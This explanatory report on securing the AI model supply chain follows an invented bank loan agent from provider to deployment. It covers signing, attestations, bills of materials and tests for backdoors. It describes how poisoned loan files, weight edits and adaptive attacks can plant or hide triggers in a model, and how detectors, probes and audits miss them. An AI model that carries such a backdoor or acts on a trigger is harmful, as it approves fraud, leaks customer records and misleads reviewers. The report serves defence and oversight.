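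A model is usually a folder of files, including weights, settings and sometimes code. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers the hashes of the individual files in that folder. Changing a settings file therefore makes the signature check fail, even if the weights are the same.

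Companies can lose private keys, and thieves can steal them. Sigstore, a system for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The publisher logs in with an account it already has, such as one on GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that identifies the account and expires soon afterwards.
3. The publisher signs the file's hash.
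4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, where users can check it and the publisher can look for signatures it didn't make.

A valid signature shows which account released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the signer was honest or careful. If a provider unknowingly trained on planted web pages, its signature on the backdoored model would still be valid. An attacker with a lookalike account could also put a valid signature on a tampered model, so the modifier has to check that the signer is the provider it expected.

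Sigstore's log doesn't record which hub supplied a copy of a model. That hardly matters for integrity, since a copy with a valid signature is identical wherever it came from, but someone investigating a bad download would want to know which hub it came from.

A signature also covers only the files that the signer included. Arif and colleagues hid their attack in a wrapper and a settings file. They point out that developers often change or add such files after signing, and that few releases on open model hubs are signed as a whole.

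### Attestations of a training run

An attestation is a signed statement about what someone did to a file. The in-toto format, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes, divides the statement into a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is the file, identified by its hash. The predicate type is the kind of claim, and the predicate is the claim itself.

SLSA, a framework for ordinary software, sets out what a statement about a build should contain. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this includes who or what built the software, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. A training run can have a similar record. In the loan case, the subject would be the finished adapter, and the predicate would give the hashes of the base model, the loan files and the training code, along with the settings, the software versions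 and the time of the run.

The dataset needs its own record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest that lists each source with its version, origin, hashes, token counts and any processing. It also recommends recording the proportions in which the trainer mixed the sources, and signing every checkpoint so the next training team can verify it before continuing.

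An ordinary attestation is only a claim, since the modifier could list one dataset and train on another. Stronger evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several research tools for this kind of work, including AIBoMGen, which produces signed records during training, and Atlas and Laminator, which use hardware to back up their records. But even proof that a model was trained on a certain dataset doesn't show that the dataset was free of poisoned data.

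### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and other AI-specific parts. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, a company with complete lists can search for every product that used it.

These lists describe contents but not how they were produced. *Agentic process evidence* points out that an AI bill of materials can name a model someone used, but does not show which work session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. In the loan case, it could list the base model and the loan files without showing that the modifier trained the model on those files.

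In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of information, covering the document itself, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security controls, the system's properties and its performance. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects to revise the guidance as AI changes, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

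In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in more than a dozen other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It covers software in general, including AI software and online services, and replaces US guidance from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The agencies want developers to produce SBOMs and buyers to request them.

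| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one someone hashed | Who hashed it |
| Signature | Which account released the files, and that nobody has changed them since | Whether the signer was honest and the data clean |
| Attestation | What a party claims it used and did | Whether the claim is true, unless hardware or a repeat of the work confirms it |
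| AI bill of materials | Which components the maker lists | Whether the list is complete, and how the maker combined the parts |

### Why re-tuning breaks a signature

Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so the provider's signature no longer matches once someone has re-tuned the weights. The check should fail in this case, because the provider never saw the new weights. But a failed check could mean either honest re-tuning or an attack.

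If the modifier keeps its adapter separate from the base model, the base model doesn't change and its signature remains valid. The modifier signs only the adapter. Once someone merges the two, neither signature is valid for the merged model.

A chain of attestations can link the new file to the old ones. In its attestation, each party lists the hashes of the files it received and the hash of the file it produced. The next party checks that its input matches the previous party's output, then writes its own attestation. The provider doesn't need to approve or even know about the re-tuning, since the modifier can refer to the hash of the published model.

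### Checking a conversion by repeating it

When an integrator converts the loan model to a smaller format, it also breaks the signature, but it can sign the converted file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the new signature proves where the file came from, but not that it was faithfully converted from the original. A dishonest integrator could sign a backdoored file. The best check is to repeat the conversion from the recorded inputs and compare hashes.

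Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could exactly repeat the conversion behind each of the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two collections had no usable file, and none of the other 198 included enough information. The original weights and any data used to guide the compression seemed to be available for up to 148 of them, but none listed the full software set-up for the conversion.

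The missing details matter because conversions done honestly can still produce different files. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation, which can slightly change the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor. One compiler setting removed most of the differences between processors and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

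If repeating a step doesn't produce an identical model, an attacker can hide changes among the harmless differences. Researchers found that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could escape their statistical checks. They also made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by changing only the row of weights for one word, and none of the checks detected the change.

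Checking a random sample of the file wouldn't help much either. The format stores weights in blocks of 256, so one such row of 4,096 weights in the loan model would fill 16 of about 31 million blocks. If the integrator repeated the conversion for 1% of the blocks, it would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of including at least one of those 16.

The integrator should record the version of the conversion tool, the compiler settings and the precision it used for each part of the model. It should also keep the exact file of statistics that guided the compression. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one of these files from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the converted model's 335 tables of weights. Repeating a conversion can't reveal poison that was already in the original weights, because a conversion done without tampering would preserve it too.

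Repeating the modifier's training exactly is probably harder, because training uses random choices and calculations whose results can vary between graphics processors. For that step, the integrator has to rely mainly on its own tests and the modifier's attestation.

### The records in the loan case

The table shows a chain for the loan agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The integrator merges the adapter into the base model and then converts the result.

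| Party | Inputs it records | Output it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data manifest, code and settings | Base model, 7c1e |
| Data supplier | Source of each loan file | 5,000 loan files, 52b9 |
| Modifier | Base model 7c1e, loan files 52b9, training code and settings | Adapter, d40a |
| Integrator | Base model 7c1e, adapter d40a, conversion settings | Converted model, 91f3 |
| Integrator | Converted model 91f3, system prompt, wrapper and settings file | Agent, 3e68 |

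The integrator also writes the agent's bill of materials, which includes the components that the provider and the modifier listed. The bank hashes the agent it receives and should get 3e68. It can then follow the matching values back to the provider and the data supplier without seeing any loan files.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the server where the integrator collects the adapter and replaces it with a poisoned one. When the integrator hashes the file, it gets b77c instead of d40a, which reveals the swap before anyone loads the adapter. But if the attacker replaces the adapter on the modifier's training machine before the modifier hashes it, the modifier will sign the poisoned adapter and every later check will pass.

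The same applies to the dataset. If someone adds the 50 Harbour Lane files to the modifier's storage after delivery, the hash will no longer be 52b9 when training starts. The modifier can check the hash and stop the run. If it doesn't check, the integrator can still find the mismatch by comparing the modifier's attestation with the supplier's delivery record. But if a supplier employee added the files before delivery, 52b9 would be the hash of the poisoned set, and the records would all agree.

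A single hash for the whole dataset is awkward because it changes even when an honest modifier removes duplicates or adds refusal examples. The supplier should also provide a signed list with a hash for every file. The modifier can then account for each difference, and 50 files that appear on nobody's list will be easy to notice.

The integrator could also record adapter d40a but merge a different one. An examiner with the base model, adapter d40a and the conversion settings could detect this by repeating the work, because the resulting file would not match 91f3. The bank may not have those inputs, so somebody has to arrange for an examiner to get them.

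### How often developers check

Public code suggests that developers rarely check the models they download. In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*). They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's data to find re-tuned versions and public applications.

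| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects naming a flagged model | 5,040 |
| Places in the code naming a flagged model | 21,313 |
| Models re-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Public applications on Hugging Face that referred to a flagged model | 1,239 |

One model for judging the tone of text appeared in 449 projects, although a scanner had flagged it for code that could run when the model was loaded. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched to the safer safetensors format.

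The researchers then analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects. They used software to trace how each program passed the model's name to the function that downloaded or loaded it, and searched for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. In 553 places, a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the flaw the scanner had reported. Of these, 272 used loading functions that lacked the relevant safeguard, and 261 left out or switched off an available one.

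Nguyen and colleagues describe a "responsibility mismatch" between frameworks, hubs and users. Frameworks, the software libraries that load models, often make their security settings optional. Hubs put a warning on the model's page, but the warning doesn't reach the program that loads the model. Users then rely on the framework's defaults. For ordinary software packages, by contrast, common tools can pin a component to its expected hash and warn developers about known flaws.

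Framework makers don't appear in the loan case's ownership table, yet they set the default security settings. They are also well placed to fix the problem. Many frameworks download models through the same few functions, so adding a warning or requiring a hash there would reach many projects.

The study gives strong evidence that developers don't normally check hashes in public code, but it has limits. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and the most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face made for testing. The pattern search kept only the most common patterns for each framework, so it could have missed checks that a few careful developers wrote. Companies may also verify models in private systems before their programs load them. The scanner looks mainly for dangerous code and file formats, so the results don't show how many models contain learned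 backdoors.

### How complete the records are

Documentation of public models is often incomplete. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to create AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the best was 68.7. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything useful.

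The overall score depends as much on the tool as on the models. Several fields, including intended use and training information, were empty in every record. Some model cards contain this information, so the tool probably failed to extract it. The finding on datasets is more useful, though a dataset's name identifies the data much less precisely than a hash of the exact files would.

There seems to be no good figure for the share of models that are signed. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using the OpenSSF specification. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, customers still have to set up the signature check themselves when they download a model to run it.

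An earlier study by Nguyen, Le and Babar, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (December 2025), looked at the security problems developers report. It shares only its title with the study by Plexal and GCSCC. The researchers used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, then read a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
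|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers discussed outdated packages and unsafe settings far more often than poisoned data, and they had practical fixes for the first two. For example, one project proposed adding checksums and signatures to its installation scripts. All six solutions for data were about keeping it confidential, and none would have revealed tampering.

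The study counts crashes and incompatible software as security problems, which inflates the first row. People also can't report poisoning they haven't noticed, so the small number of complaints about data doesn't mean that poisoning is rare. The lack of solutions is more informative because it suggests that developers who worry about their data have few established methods to copy.

### Cost, secrecy and unread records

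Companies object that this record-keeping is too burdensome. Hashing the 16-gigabyte loan model takes roughly a minute on an ordinary server, and signing takes almost no time, but the work adds up when it is repeated at every step. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current systems have to process a whole model again after a small update, and that signing becomes much more complex as more parties take part. This is a real burden for a company that saves hundreds of checkpoints of a very large model. The loan modifier trains only one small adapter at a time, so it could produce its records automatically at the end of each run. It can reserve hardware-backed attestation for cases where the integrator has reason to doubt its word.

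Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some records. A provider may not want competitors to know which archives it licensed, and the modifier can't publish customers' loan files. Both can publish a hash of the full record and keep the record private. If there is a dispute later, an outside examiner can read the record and use the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten it. But a hash doesn't help the modifier judge the provider's data before using the model, so the provider still has to disclose something about its sources, at least to an examiner both sides trust.

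The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the records. Flagged models still appeared in 5,040 GitHub projects despite public warnings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 guidance describes an AI bill of materials alone as "not sufficient" and recommends connecting it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities. Schleifer's *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026), an interview with Allan Friedman, a pioneer of software bills of materials, also covers what organisations should do with these lists.

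It is best to have software check the records. Red Hat already distributes a tool that can verify a model's signature before a server runs it. The bank could set its servers to reject any agent whose hash isn't 3e68 or whose chain of records is incomplete, and to alert a named employee. It could also compare the bill of materials with new security warnings every night. Staff would then need to look at the records only when a check failed or when they had to decide whether to accept a model with missing records.

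## Testing a model before accepting it

Accurate records can't show that a model is free of backdoors, so each company that receives the model also has to test it. Testing reveals a lot about how the model handles ordinary inputs but much less about hidden behaviour, because the tester has to guess the trigger the attacker chose. Several methods find simple backdoors fairly often, but most of their results come from tests against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. The bank therefore needs limits on what the agent can do as well as test results.

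### What 1,000 clean prompts show

Suppose the integrator runs 1,000 applications through the loan agent and finds no bad approvals. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the integrator can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 0.3% of the time on applications like the ones it tested.

That is no help with a rare trigger. The table assumes that one input in 100,000 contains the trigger.

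| Inputs | Expected number with the trigger | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test prompts | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 test prompts | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 test prompts | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 live requests | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Testing exposes the problem only if the agent also misbehaves when it meets the trigger. If it does so only half the time, the integrator needs about 600,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

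Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the trigger turns up at random. No genuine past application names Harbour Lane Holdings, so the integrator could test the agent on a million of them and never set off the backdoor. Once the agent is in use, a fraudster could submit ten applications with that name in one afternoon. A tester therefore gains more from looking for unusual inputs than from running more of the usual ones.

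### Searching for the trigger

Nobody can try every possible trigger. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this Microsoft study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

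1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, and the outputs often include pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. It collects phrases that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the phrase almost separately from the question, its answer may become unusually predictable, or the answer may differ sharply from the normal one.
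4. It takes the ten most suspicious phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because approximate versions often activate the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

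The scanner needs the model's files, so the loan modifier could run it but a customer of a paid service could not. The modifier would have to change the last step to count how often a phrase turns a refusal into an approval, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how alike the model's answers became, or how often its code was insecure. They also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor through re-tuning, so their results may not apply to poison in the base model's web data.

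In the same study, Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while two rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say both rivals scored below the rates published by their developers. The Microsoft team has an obvious interest in how its competitors' tools perform, but the gap between the published and re-tested rates is a good reason to distrust any scanner's figures until someone else has checked them.

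An outside test cast doubt on the Microsoft scanner's main assumption. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. They used short outputs and tested only the memorisation step, not the whole scanner. But the result suggests that the method will work poorly when the trigger is a topic or a tone with no fixed wording.

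Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A trigger can also be split across a conversation so that no single message contains all of it, as in work cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

### Searching when the attacker's aim is known

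Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. A model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a question changes the language of the answer. A scanner that reported every such rule would overwhelm the tester with false alarms.

The argument is persuasive for a general scanner, but it is less of an obstacle in the loan case. The bank can list what it most fears the model will do: approve bad loans, run commands and send customer records to outsiders. The list may be incomplete, but it is short and specific enough for a tester to use.

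Triggers were hard to find even when the backdoor's aim was known. Hughes and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then tried to recover the triggers with full access to the weights. One method automatically adjusts a prompt until the model stops refusing harmful requests. Neither the standard version nor an improved one recovered the planted trigger, because both found other text that had the same effect. Another method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

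Trying tokens one by one often showed that the planted trigger worked, but many other tokens worked too. In one model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. The backdoored models were also easier to manipulate in general. Detecting that something was wrong with a model was therefore much easier than identifying the trigger. Detection alone may be enough for a company deciding whether to accept a model, since it can reject a suspicious one without finding the trigger.

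### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing an input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input. If a trigger puts a poisoned model into a distinctive internal state, a probe may detect that state before the model produces any output.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites early results in which probes detected when purpose-built sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of contrasting statements that gave no hint of the trigger.

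An AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Suppose a threshold catches every trigger and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. If ten out of a million live requests contained triggers, the bank would have to examine about 10,000 false alarms to find them.

A probe also reacts only to inputs the model receives. If none of the test applications mentions Harbour Lane, the probe has nothing to detect. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring the agent in use than for testing it beforehand. The bank could run one because it holds the weights and sees the live applications, but it would need software that exposes the activations. If the bank used a paid service instead, only the provider could run the probe.

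Probes can miss some backdoors. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a trigger made a model switch languages, but probes for language still classified the input as English through the middle and later layers. The signal travelled through a part of the activations that those probes didn't measure.

### Trying to switch a backdoor off

An operator can try to push a model out of the state that a probe detects before bad behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Directions taken from the six questions behind Anthropic's earlier probes worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

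A steering direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a company that knew the trigger could simply block it. Steering can also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss.

One likely reason for the failure is that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separate processes inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, but the researchers could find those features because they knew the trigger. The loan modifier couldn't rely on steering to make a suspicious model safe.

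### Comparing a model with its base

Probes and test prompts both need inputs that resemble those the attacker intended. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining the weights instead, since providers often release weights but keep the training data private. A tester who also has the original weights can subtract them from the released ones and study what changed.

Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). This comparison works well against someone who edits a finished model, because a few large changes stand out from the widespread ones that legitimate re-tuning makes.

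The original model isn't always available. *Lazare, veni foras*, the full paper on that backdoor by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes a detector that an AI agent built to work without the original. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 models on a hub have this kind of backdoor.

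| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 clean models | 969 | 9,021 |

Only about 1% of the flagged models would be backdoored, so a flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an attack. Among the models that passed, about one in 10,000 would have the backdoor, down from one in 1,000 before the test.

Comparing a re-tuned model with its base version also helps find backdoors that training creates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a re-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, which helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours.

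But a comparison shows only what changed between two versions. If the provider's web data was poisoned, the loan modifier's base model already has the backdoor, and comparing it with the re-tuned model may show nothing unusual. The modifier can make this comparison because it has both models. The integrator can too if it downloads the base, but it should preferably compare them before it converts the weights, because conversion changes nearly all of them. The bank would need the unconverted model as well as the one it runs.

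### Scanning the training data

Whoever holds the training data can check it directly for poison. Rosser and colleagues note that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the bad behaviour is obvious from the text. It works less well when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset. For those cases they developed GradDiff, which identified the hidden trait in deliberately poisoned datasets without any prior description of it. However, they had matching clean datasets from the same experiment, which a buyer of loan files rarely has.

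The Harbour Lane files would be easier to find. The modifier could list the share of badly indebted applicants from each employer in its files who got a loan. If lenders normally approve 5% of such applicants, the chance that they would approve all 50 from one employer is about 1 in 10⁶⁵, so the modifier could see that something is wrong without knowing a false-alarm rate.

An attacker could use a combination of details instead, such as a certain job title with a certain postcode. With 1,000 recorded details there are 499,500 pairs. A test that wrongly flags one pair in 10,000 would produce about 50 false leads, and combinations of three would produce far more.

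The integrator and the bank hold neither the loan files nor the web data, so they have to rely on what the modifier and the provider tell them, unless they arrange for an outside examiner.

### Attackers who know the test

A published detector is available to attackers as well as defenders. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. In tests on two small models, it recovered an exact token of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then adapted the attack to the method, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. In the eight models where the attacker hid the change behind random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

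In the other eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights. A better rule for combining the rankings from those places might recover it, though an attacker could presumably adapt to that too.

The benchmark by Hughes and colleagues includes backdoors trained to produce the same activations as a clean model, which would make them harder for a probe to detect. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger, which would remove one of their scanner's advantages.

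| Method | Access it needs | Who can run it in the loan case | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | The ability to send inputs | Everyone | Almost none with a rare trigger | Depends on the test |
| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | Modifier, integrator, bank | 36 of 41 fixed outputs; 5 of 6 insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Trigger search with a known aim (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights and the attacker's aim | Modifier, integrator, bank | Trigger recovered 42% of the time at best | Many other tokens had the same effect |
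| Probes | Activations, and an input with the trigger | Bank, while the agent runs | AUROC above 99% in purpose-built models | Depends on the threshold |
| Weight audit without the base (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | Modifier, integrator, bank | 91.4% of edited models | 9.7% |
| Reading the trigger from weights (Khilar) | Weights | Modifier, integrator | 14 of 14, then 0 of 16 after the attacker adapted | No rate that applies to 8-billion-parameter models |
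| Training-data scan | The data | Modifier for loan files; provider for web data | Hidden trait identified in controlled datasets | No rate that applies to loan files |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because each team planted different backdoors in different models. None of them is the probability that a scan would find a backdoor in the loan model.

### Limits that still work when detection fails

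Pogorelec quotes a published statement by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The Microsoft team advises assuming that a bad model might get through and restricting what it can do. Zeng and colleagues point out that the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the change to the weights.

Only the integrator and the bank can set these limits, because they decide which tools the agent has and which network it runs on.

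| Hidden behaviour | Limit that reduces the damage |
|---|---|
| Downloads and runs an attacker's program | Run the agent in isolation and allow connections only to listed services |
| Sends customer records to an outsider | Give the agent only the records for the application in front of it |
| Approves a bad loan | Send risky applications to a person under a fixed rule outside the model |
| Misleads the person who reviews it | Show the reviewer the original records as well as the agent's summary |

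The bank could use ordinary software to send every applicant with more than three missed payments to a loan officer, whatever the agent recommends. Changing the model's weights would not affect this fixed rule. If the bank instead checked a random 10% of approvals, it would have only a 47% chance of seeing at least one of six fraudulent loans.

Human approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of similar cases tend to stop reading them closely. The bank should require it only for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as paying out money or changing the agent's permissions. The bank should also log every command, file change and network connection so that staff can investigate when something looks wrong.

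### An acceptance procedure for the loan model

The modifier, the integrator and the bank each accept something different, so each needs its own checks. The figures here are illustrative.

1. The modifier checks the base model's hash and signature, then runs a trigger search and a weight audit before it spends anything on training.
2. It scans the loan files for employers, addresses and other details with suspicious approval rates.
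3. After training, it repeats the trigger search and the weight audit, because clean training can bring out a backdoor that was barely visible before. It also runs its safety tests and the name-swapping test described below.
4. The integrator subtracts the base model from the merged model and confirms that the difference matches the adapter. It then converts the weights and repeats the tests on the converted file.
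5. It runs the complete agent in an isolated copy of the bank's systems, with invented customers and fake passwords, and logs everything the agent tries to do.
6. The bank runs the agent alongside its loan officers for three months while the officers make every decision. It then allows automatic approvals only within its caps and fixed rules.

In the name-swapping test, the modifier takes 20 applications that any lender would refuse and runs each of them with every employer named in the loan files. With 1,200 employers, that makes 24,000 runs. Suppose the model wrongly approves 2% of these applications in normal use. If the modifier investigates any employer that gets at least five of its 20 applications approved, it should expect about 0.05 false alarms by chance across the whole list.

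Harbour Lane would stand out. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would produce about 18 approvals, and one that works half the time would produce at least five in more than 99% of tests. The test can't find a name that appears only in the provider's web data, so the modifier also needs the scans of the base model.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A file doesn't match its record and nobody can explain the difference | Reject |
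| A name or phrase repeatedly turns refusals into approvals | Reject, even if its origin is unknown |
| On ordinary applications, the agent tries a fake password or contacts an unlisted address | Reject, unless the integrator traces it to a fault outside the model and fixes it |
| A weight audit raises an alarm but nobody finds a trigger | Hold the model and compare it with its declared base; reject it if the supplier can't explain the flagged weights |
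| The supplier won't name the base model | Reject for automatic approvals |
| Every test passes, but the bank can't restrict the agent or review its decisions | Reject |
| Every test passes and the limits are in place | Accept this version only |

Judging by Microsoft's figures, a modifier that rejected every base model that set off an alarm would discard about one clean model in ten. That is a small loss before training, when the modifier can download another model the same day. Once the integrator has built an agent around the model, a false alarm could waste months of work, so the modifier should apply the strictest standard at the start. If the weights are updated, testing restarts at the first check the change affects, and the bank should keep the old version running until the new one passes.

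## Writing the division into contracts

The bank can refuse to buy an agent whose supplier won't name the base model. Once it has bought the agent, it usually needs a contract that requires the supplier to disclose such information. Standard contracts help very little, because large providers sell their models "as is", limit their liability, and offer legal protection mostly for intellectual property claims. The companies therefore have to negotiate most of the security duties themselves.

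The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise buyers to discuss security with suppliers early and to write the requirements and the division of responsibilities into the contract. A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, because the supplier can still lose the sale.

Each contract also has to match the next one in the chain, because separate contracts create blind spots at the hand-overs, as CoSAI warns. Suppose the integrator promises to tell the bank about poisoning within 24 hours, but the modifier has promised the integrator nothing. The modifier could keep quiet for months without either company breaking a contract.

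### What paid services promise

The *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, require Anthropic to protect customers' confidential information with at least reasonable care. They do not warrant that the model's outputs are accurate or free of errors, and they leave customers to judge whether the outputs suit their purposes.

Neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can recover lost profits or other indirect losses. A bank that pays €8,000 a month could recover at most €24,000 for a problem that appeared after three months, and €96,000 for one that appeared after a year.

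Anthropic also gives an indemnity, a promise to cover outsiders' claims against the customer, but only those about intellectual property. The cap doesn't apply to this indemnity, which excludes claims that arise from the customer's modifications, the customer's data, or use of the service with other companies' technology. The indemnity wouldn't cover the bank if rejected applicants sued it because of a backdoor. Customers, in turn, must cover outsiders' claims against Anthropic that relate to data they supplied, also without a cap.

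OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, include a similar indemnity for intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features, altered the output, or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. Customers are responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf, and for any decisions they make with its financial services. OpenAI's liability seems to be capped at 12 months' payments, according to a machine-generated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

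Beta services come with even less protection. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limits liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities and doesn't promise that customers' content in them will be secure. A modifier should check whether the re-tuning service it plans to use is still in beta.

Providers can fairly argue for a cap on their liability for ordinary errors, since they can't know what each customer will do with a model, and a customer paying €96,000 a year could lose millions. That argument is much weaker if the provider knew about a poisoned dataset and told nobody, because only the provider could have warned the customer. A buyer with enough bargaining power should ask for a separate, higher cap for faults the provider knew about and didn't disclose.

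### Who answers for a re-tuned version

Standard terms tend to make the customer responsible for the risks of re-tuning. An older set of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, treats creating, validating or fine-tuning a customised model as a modification by the customer, so the indemnity's exclusion for modifications applies. Under the same terms, the technology Anthropic supplies to Amazon gives Anthropic no access to customers' prompts or outputs, so Anthropic would be poorly placed to notice a backdoor in a re-tuned version.

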